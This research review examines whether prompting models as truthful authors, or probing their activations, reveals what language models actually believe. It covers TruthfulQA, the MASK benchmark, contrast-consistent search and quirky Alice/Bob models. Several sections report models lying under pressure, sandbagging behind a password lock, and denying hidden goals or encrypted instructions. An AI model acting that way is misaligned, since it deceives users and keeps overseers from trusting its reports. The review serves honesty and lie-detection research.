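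Two-thirds of Professor Smith's informative answers were still false, a poor result for an author who is supposed to speak only when certain. One person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access gave true and informative answers to 87% of them. GPT-3 may not have known the right answers, or it may have given too much weight to less careful authors despite the prompt. Lin and colleagues say it would be hard to tell whether a model "knows" an answer that it doesn't give.

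The harmful prompt lowered the share of true and informative answers by 7 points, more than twice what the helpful prompt added. Fine-tuning Alpaca on untruthful answers also had a clearer effect on its answers to new questions than fine-tuning it on truthful ones.

Lin and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with the default prompt, which makes that prompt look worse than it is. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more without testing them. On those 380, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.28 with the default prompt, 0.32 with no prompt and 0.60 with the helpful one. The selection therefore does not explain most of the helpful prompt's advantage, though answering "I have no comment" still raises the score.

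They also set the temperature to zero, so the comparison shows only GPT-3's most likely answer under each prompt. They compared the probabilities of true and false answers only under the default prompt, so these results don't show what credence one would have read from the professor's answers.

### What a TruthfulQA score measures now

The decline with size soon reversed in models trained on human feedback or on more carefully filtered text. In 2025, Lin and colleagues released a version of the test in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human score on this version.

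Namjoo and colleagues also show that scoring above chance on the new version doesn't require factual knowledge. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words, and never showed it the questions. It picked out true answers 69% of the time, against 50% by chance, and 62.5% of the time without the count of negative words. Chandak and colleagues, whom they cite, reached 83% with a small language model that saw only the two answers.

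TruthfulQA rewards contrary answers, so a warning about common myths might raise a model's score just by making it deny more claims. Namjoo and colleagues removed the most predictable pairs, leaving 476 on which their classifier does little better than chance. Someone repeating the Professor Smith experiment could start with those pairs.

*HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of the reference answers are also wrong or outdated, so a perfectly truthful author would lose points. An outside researcher who checked 100 questions for Lin and colleagues chose a different answer from theirs on 7%, although they suspect that some of those choices were mistakes.

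### Fourteen conversations with an honest assistant

A prompt can give examples of a truthful author's writing instead of describing the author. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted base models with up to 52 billion parameters using 14 fictional conversations they had written, about 4,600 words in all. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate.

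A prompt gives a model information about the text it is partway through, while fine-tuning changes its predictions about text in general. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list will have learned something about counting, but it won't predict that its next text begins with 64.

Askell and colleagues also trained models to produce the same probabilities without the prompt as the original models gave with it. On TruthfulQA, this slightly improved the largest models' scores and reversed the tendency of larger models to do worse. An early version of the paper reported results from a non-standard form of the test. The researchers corrected this after Lin and colleagues pointed out the error.

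Using examples from TruthfulQA itself as the prompt worked much better than using the 14 conversations. Askell and colleagues took this as a sign that imitative falsehoods are not a hard problem in themselves. For the proposal, the result suggests that a record of rejecting myths specifies an author better than a record of general honesty. The examples may also have taught the model that the answer is usually "no".

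Askell and colleagues worry that prompting may only lead a model to imitate some blend of the writers in its training text. An honest human assistant can say that she will book a flight, but a language model that imitates her will say so even if it has no way to book one, and its statement will then be false. They therefore want a model to be honest about its own abilities and knowledge.

### Honesty without accuracy

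A score for true answers doesn't measure honesty in this sense, because a model that knows more will score higher even if it is no more willing to say what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. Suppose a model believes that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 9%, when the actual rate was 11.4%. The model is honest but inaccurate if it says 9%, and it is lying if it says 5% to please an employer.

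Ren and colleagues first question the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods as another such situation. To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues then ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They record no belief if these answers are inconsistent.

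The 30 models the researchers tested, all from early 2025 or before, often lied. Among the better-known ones, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 84% of the time.

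Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small, older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, by 12.2% and 8.8%. The score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, so an evasive answer counts the same as an honest one. Like Professor Smith, the models might have improved partly by declining to answer.

### Models that conceal what they know

Later that year, Anthropic researchers compared such prompts with other ways of making models honest (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*). They used five settings in which a version of Claude makes statements that it seems to believe are false. Two settings use an ordinary released model, and three use models trained to conceal something.

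| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Misstates facts in a role that rewards lying | Answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harm pressure | Picks wrong answers for users who seem to intend harm | Picks right answers when asked neutrally |
| Password lock | Fails mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems at least 75% of the time with it |
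| Secret constraint | Denies having an encrypted instruction | Obeys the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Denies a goal that it was trained to pursue | Reveals signs of the goal when prompted in unusual ways |

No method in these settings could use the right answers. So if an instruction to be honest makes a model solve more problems, the improvement can't come from someone teaching it the mathematics.

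On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning them on unrelated examples of honest confessions raised this to 52%, and adding honesty prompts raised it to 65%. Prompts also helped without fine-tuning, but they helped less in settings where the model had the most to conceal. In the hidden-goal setting, models were honest 36% of the time after fine-tuning and 10% of the time with prompting alone.

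Repeated attempts eliminated much of this difference. In the hidden-goal setting, at least one of four prompted answers was honest about as often as a single answer from the best combined method. This helps an investigator who can check a confession, but not someone who wants to read a credence from the model, who would have to know which of the four answers to believe.

Two of the prompts closely resemble the proposal. In one, a human author says that he writes the part of an AI assistant and will reveal his thoughts as he writes. In the other, the assistant refuses to answer but says that the user probably has some guesses, and the model then writes the *user's* next message. Wang and colleagues found that both worked surprisingly well. A model can evidently give information when writing as someone else that it withholds when writing as the assistant.

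Training a separate "honest-only" persona, which was supposed to have the assistant's knowledge without its dishonesty, was less successful. The persona still lied sometimes, and training it to be honest also made the ordinary assistant more honest. In these models, at least, the two personas were not independent, and a prompt could not cleanly switch between them.

### Words that match a model's uncertainty

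A truthful author also has to be truthful about how sure she is. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether models do this in ordinary language. They split a response into *N* assertions and scored it by

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\big|$$

Here dec(*A*ₙ) is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how decisively the response makes an assertion. The internal confidence, conf(*A*ₙ), is the share of 20 further responses that agree with the assertion. Suppose a model flatly asserts one thing (decisiveness 1) and all 20 responses support it (confidence 1). It also says that another thing is "possibly" true (decisiveness of, say, 0.4), and 18 of the 20 support that (confidence 0.9). The gaps are 0 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75.

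The match was poor across 16 models and 10 sets of questions, and simply asking models to express their uncertainty improved it only slightly. Liu and colleagues improved the score by up to 61% with prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time.

A high score doesn't mean that the model is right, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 21 times with complete confidence gets a perfect score. The words may not express a credence either, since responses can also vary because the text could have several likely authors. Liu and colleagues chose this measure partly because the uncertainty measures they tried first didn't match the models' wording well. Their prompts bring a model's words closer to the spread of its answers, which is useful to a reader but doesn't show whose uncertainty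 the words express.

### Stopping a lie or changing the author

Suppose a model writes that a broken mirror brings bad luck, but when prompted to be truthful, it writes that the glass will just shatter. Perhaps the model believed all along that the superstition was false, and the prompt stopped it from saying otherwise. Or perhaps the model had no opinion of its own, and predicted a superstitious writer's answer after the plain prompt and a professor's answer after the truthful one. The score rises by one question in either case, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

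MASK and the Anthropic study appear to support the first explanation, because both establish what the model believes before counting a statement as a lie. But much of their evidence for the belief is what the model says when asked neutrally, and a skeptic could attribute that answer to another simulated author. On that reading, the model says one thing when playing a campaign worker and another when playing a helpful assistant, and an honesty prompt returns it to the assistant role. Ren and colleagues avoid this dispute by defining a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. Wang and colleagues accept that a model might have different beliefs in two contexts, neither of which is the "real" one.

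In the password setting, "changing the author" describes what happens almost literally. The developers trained the model to imitate a strong version of Claude when the prompt contained the password and a weak one when it didn't. An honesty prompt that restores the right answers may only have switched the model from imitating the weak version to imitating the strong one. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the model recognizes its wrong solutions as wrong. When they had the model write the user's next reply, this simulated user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones.

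The model obeys the encrypted instruction, so it must have decoded it. After honesty fine-tuning, and with an honesty prompt added, it can also say what the instruction was. Whoever the model is simulating at that point, its answer depends on information the network had decoded. I think this is the best evidence here that training and prompting for honesty can together bring out what a network has learned, though developers had trained the model to follow such instructions and the encrypted message was in its context.

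TruthfulQA can't provide this kind of evidence. Lin and colleagues took its true answers from Wikipedia and other published sources, so a model could get every question right by predicting what a careful encyclopedia editor would write. The test has no case like the two medicines, where the editor would be wrong and the network has the information to give a better answer.

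## Whether the author's belief can be told apart from the model's own

In the example of the two medicines, the network has learned of a danger that doctors don't know about. If it combines what it has learned into an estimate of the harm, that estimate must be somewhere in its activations. A researcher who found the estimate could compare it with the answer the network predicts a doctor would give.

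The usual tool for telling the two beliefs apart is a truth probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations on a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. The researcher would look for statements to which the probe gives a high probability and the predicted expert a low one, or the reverse. However, representing what various people *think* is true also helps a network predict text, and the probe might pick up one of those representations instead of the model's own belief.

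### Contrast-consistent search

People normally train a probe on statements that they have labeled as true or false, so the probe may learn to predict what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They looked for a feature with the logical structure of truth, using a method called contrast-consistent search:

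1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a pair.
2. Run the network on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
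4. Pick a direction in the space of activations, and use it to turn each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the direction to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

If $p^+$ is the number for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the number for the "No" text, the loss for a pair is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency, and is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence. It adds 0.25 to the loss when both numbers are 0.5, and nothing when either is 0. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. The probe's probability for "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85.

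The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gave 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one would also have zero loss. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the model gave more probability was right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after a correction for models that favor one answer regardless of the question. A probe trained on labeled answers reached 83.7%, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap between the corrected model answers and the labeled probe. An early review, *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, called the four-point gain too small. Christiano thought it unsurprising that a probe could match direct questioning, since a network's activations probably contain something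 close to the answer it is about to give.

A different test, by Burns and colleagues, is more relevant to the proposal. They began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, which should make a careless author more likely. This lowered the corrected accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models kept answering correctly despite the misleading prompt, so their results don't show whether the probe would stay accurate when a model's answers got worse.

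### Whose opinion a probe finds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter "z", instead of truth. Such a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question contains a "z", and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. Truth might still be the feature that training finds most easily, but the loss provides no reason to expect this.

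According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and the method then finds the next most prominent one, which may not be truth.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many probes instead distinguished the two words perfectly.

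They then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, with whom everyone agrees, and gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether each review was positive or negative. The probes mostly recovered Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This is a problem for using a probe to check the idealized author, because a prompt that makes an expert's opinion prominent may lead the probe to find the same opinion.

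In a further experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic, always correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't state her opinion of the text being tested. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods that don't use labels usually gave the right topic.

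Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether the probes tracked a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the last word of the text matched the word in Alice's opinion. This explanation works less well for the company experiment, where Alice hadn't given an opinion to match.

Farquhar and colleagues also put the instructions given to Professor Smith in the TruthfulQA experiments before a set of true-or-false questions. This made the probes more accurate with Chinchilla, and so did the same instructions without the professor. The differences were less systematic in other models. They see this sensitivity to the prompt as a defect, because an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge.

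But the prompt may also have changed what the network computed, as Burns expected a suitable prompt to do. The improvement could just as easily have come from a change in which features were most prominent.

### Alice and Bob

A probe would be easier to judge if researchers knew when a model's answers departed from the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for this purpose. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models that learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the right answer with one added to the first digit, so he accepts 17 + 25 = 52 and rejects 42.

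The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the right answer is also the answer the network is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. With Bob, the two answers differ, and probes on the network's middle layers mostly tracked the right one.

Mallen and colleagues measured this by the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. They compared each result with two reference scores, a low one from a probe trained to predict Bob's errors and a high one from a probe trained on correct answers with Alice. The best method covered 89% of the distance between the two references. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still covered 75%, scoring 0.79 where the low reference was 0.53 and the high one was 0.87.

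Probes on the later layers sometimes matched Bob's answer, perhaps because the network eventually has to output it. A researcher who chose the wrong layer could therefore mistake the simulated author's answer for the network's own.

Contrast-consistent search did worse than the best labeled probes. It covered 54% of the distance on the hard questions, and only 15% when the researchers trained it on both easy and hard questions with both characters. This is disappointing because the method's main attraction is that it can learn from questions without known answers. It did have the advantage of rarely switching to Bob's answers.

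Mallen and colleagues also found a way to detect untruthful answers without knowing the truth. They recorded the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on other questions. With the best probes, a random hard question with Bob scored as more unusual than one with Alice about 95% of the time. A similar detector might warn someone that a model was answering unusually, but it wouldn't supply the right answer.

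These experiments show that a network can represent the right answer while predicting someone who gets it wrong, but not that the answer is the network's own. Alice is always right, so a probe for "what Alice would say" would behave like a probe for "what is true". Joshi and colleagues' small networks also computed a truthful agent's answer regardless of who was writing. In the quirky models, the proposal would work without any probe, since putting Alice's name in the prompt produces the right answer. A harder test would make Alice wrong about some questions on which the network has better information, as the doctor is about the medicines. On those questions, a probe trained on other questions would have to match either Alice's answers or the facts.

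### When probes and answers disagree

A disagreement between a probe and a model's answer is also weak evidence that the model has a more accurate belief than its answer expresses. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, base models that were small even at the time. The study took each model's answer from its output probabilities and trained a linear probe on labeled examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J.

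| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general knowledge) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (school science) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate on all three. Most disagreements were on questions where the probe or GPT-J's answer was uncertain, so the probe's higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-J was hiding what it knew. In some cases GPT-J gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, which the researchers call confabulation. In others, the probe did better on some questions and GPT-J's answers did better on the rest. They call this heterogeneity, and it explains why averaging the two could be more accurate than either alone.

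Liu, Casper and colleagues use "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong. They found a significant number of these cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The model's answers on CREAK were no better than chance, and the researchers think a better prompt would probably have changed the pattern.

The comparison also favors the probe because it learned from many labeled examples, while the model answered without any. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

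For the proposal, the size of a disagreement matters less than the confidence on each side. If a predicted doctor gives a 0.99 probability that the medicines are safe and a probe gives 0.55, the probe's figure may only reflect the network's lack of information. A figure of 0.05 from a probe that was well calibrated on similar questions would be much better evidence of something the doctor doesn't know.

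### What would make a probe's output a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a feature inside a network has to meet four standards before it is useful to call it a belief. They treat all four as matters of degree.

- **Accuracy**: on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed, the feature should mostly match the facts.
- **Coherence**: it should roughly obey the laws of probability and give the same result when someone rewords a sentence.
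- **Uniformity**: the same feature should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use**: the model should use the feature to decide what text to output.

Accuracy is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being easy to verify online and being accepted by the scientific community. In earlier work, they tested probes that another team had trained for accuracy alone. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

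Coherence alone doesn't show that a set of beliefs is the model's own, since what most Westerners believe can also be fairly coherent. A researcher also can't study a model's beliefs just by offering it bets, as she might with a person, because the model can't receive the money and may not want it. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network, where researchers can observe and change every number.

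In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four standards to current language models. They trained linear probes on whole layers and on single attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate, and training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays in a system.

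This is the strongest evidence so far that models contain something belief-like, but a representation of an expert's opinion could pass the same four tests. It would be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent and similar across subjects. The network would also use it, since it can't predict what an expert would say without it.

A more specific test of use might distinguish the author's belief from the model's own. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that seems to represent whether the two medicines are harmful together, and shifts the activations along it. If the direction represents the harm itself, the shift should change the network's predictions of patients' blood tests. If it represents medical opinion, the shift should change the network's predictions of what doctors will write, but not its predictions of the blood tests. Mendozza and Søgaard's result shows that researchers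 can steer models this way, but not that they can find a direction this specific.

### What happens to the representation during a role

If a network had a belief of its own, one might expect that belief to stay the same while the network predicted different characters. The quirky models fit this expectation in their middle layers. So do some of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models, in which a truth probe still favored the fact the model had learned to deny. But the internal signs of falsity disappeared in the models that learned to accept whatever was inside a special tag. A change in the representation may depend on whether training teaches a model to *say* something false or to treat it as true.

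*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* suggests why a probe might confuse a character's belief with the facts. Three models, from 7 to 14 billion parameters, seem to store what a character believes and what is really the case in the same kind of internal slot, and a separate mechanism selects which one the question asks for. Swapping the part of the activations that carries a belief into a question about reality, or the reverse, moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way. The slot apparently doesn't record whose view it holds, so a probe that read only the slot could find the value "blue" without revealing whether the box is blue or a character thinks it is.

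How strongly a character's opinion affects a model also depends on the model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models on factual questions after the prompt had expressed a belief about the facts. Larger models went along with that belief less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions went along with it less than base models. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues found that probes inside an instruction-tuned model clearly followed Alice's opinion only after she repeated it emphatically. These results suggest that an author's opinion is most likely to displace the model's own estimate, if it has one, in base models, which suit the proposal best.

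Instead of reading activations from outside, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona in the model to report what the model knows, on the grounds that an internal persona can draw on the model's own states directly. The persona acts as an author, as in the proposal, and has access to the network, as a probe does. But if people judge its reports during training, it may become another human simulator.

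Researchers also can't simply ask a model why it gave its answers. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two invented profiles with graded attributes, then compared the attribute a model named as most important with the one that best explained its choices. The choices followed a systematic pattern, but the stated reasons only partly matched it. The pattern agrees with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a strong model's answers and bets are consistent with each other. The partial match is another reason not to rely on an author's account of why she answered as she did.

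### Questions no human can answer

Burns proposed a way to tell a network's own belief from its representation of human opinion. On a question that no human can answer, a human's credence should be about 0.5. If the network has the information to answer it, its own credence should be close to 0 or 1. A researcher who had found a feature for each could therefore identify the network's own belief as the one close to 0 or 1 on such questions.

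Telling the author's belief apart from the model's own requires questions where people have no reason to lean either way. Asking whether a given lottery ticket will win next week doesn't work, because experts can't name the winning ticket but are confident that any given one will lose. A researcher could instead ask whether some quantity is above or below the experts' middle estimate, which should put their credence at 0.5.

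She would also need controls, because someone can be confident without knowledge, as an astrologer might be about questions nobody can answer. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest including claims a model couldn't have a reasonable opinion about, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even." The table shows how three features should behave if the network has a well-calibrated estimate of its own.

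| Question | Expert opinion | Network's own estimate | Astrologer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts know the answer | Confident and right | Confident and right | Confident, right or wrong |
| Only the network has the information | Near 0.5 | Confident and usually right | Confident, right by luck |
| Nobody has the information | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Confident, right by luck |
| Experts share a mistake | Confident and wrong | Confident and usually right | Confident, right or wrong |

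Burns's test uses the second row. The two medicines belong in the last row, where the doctor and the network are both confident, so a researcher can't use the test there to tell which feature is which. She would first have to identify the features on questions like those in the second row, and then assume that they mean the same thing when she asks about the medicines.

Contrast-consistent search, the method she uses to find the features, also affects the test because it penalizes a probe for giving 0.5. Training the probe on questions people can't answer would therefore push even a representation of human opinion towards false certainty. It would be safer to train on questions people can answer and use the others only for testing.

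Burns assumed that a network would consistently represent only a few features that resemble truth. A researcher could list them by finding one, then searching for another that is consistent but uncorrelated with those already found. He usually imagined two to eight candidates, and thought even about a thousand might be manageable. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more. They argue that representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a network predict text from the internet. A longer list makes it more likely that some feature will pass the test by luck. With 20 yes-or-no questions, a feature that is right half the time has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right. With five questions, about 30 out of a thousand such features would get them all right.

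One of the features might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, which would be just as confident as the network's own estimate. Burns had a rough, untested idea for telling these two apart too. They disagree exactly where the misaligned AI would lie, and that AI would have to keep track of its lies. The disagreements should therefore be easier to predict from the activations behind the misaligned AI's answers than from those behind the network's own estimate.

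To check the answers, the researcher would need questions that proofs or events settle after the network's training ends. If one feature predicted the answers confidently and correctly while the expert's predicted answer stayed near 0.5, the network would contain information that conditioning on a human expert leaves out.

### Doing better than the people in the training data

Evidence that models do better than their human teachers is relevant here, but it can have several explanations. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, describes a method for bringing out a base model's skills without human labels. The method did about as well as training on human labels at recognizing common misconceptions, checking solutions to mathematics problems and judging which answers are helpful. The researchers also used it to train a chat assistant from the base version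 of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, and this assistant outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

So people who label answers can hold a model back, as they would with the medicines. But other people wrote the model's training text, and it may have learned the better answers from them. The result supports training on something other than human judgment more than it supports the idea that the model knew something no human knew.

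A model can also outperform every writer in its training text by combining their knowledge. Suppose each of ten doctors is firmly mistaken about a different tenth of all medicines and right about the rest. For any medicine, nine of the ten are right. A model that predicts what a doctor would say will assign the right answer a probability of 0.9, so its most probable answer will always be right.

Whether an expert prompt keeps this advantage would depend on how specific it is. "A doctor will answer" keeps all ten doctors in the mixture. If the prompt describes one of them closely enough to identify her, the model should also predict her mistakes, and its accuracy would fall to 90%. No published experiment seems to test this with expert prompts.

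The 0.9 in this example is the share of doctors who agree, and every doctor is certain. If the prompt asks for a stated probability, each predicted doctor will give a number near 0 or 1, and their average will again be about 0.9. Someone who took this as the model's credence would be underconfident, because the majority is right about every medicine. Combining the doctors' answers also wouldn't correct a mistake that all ten share.
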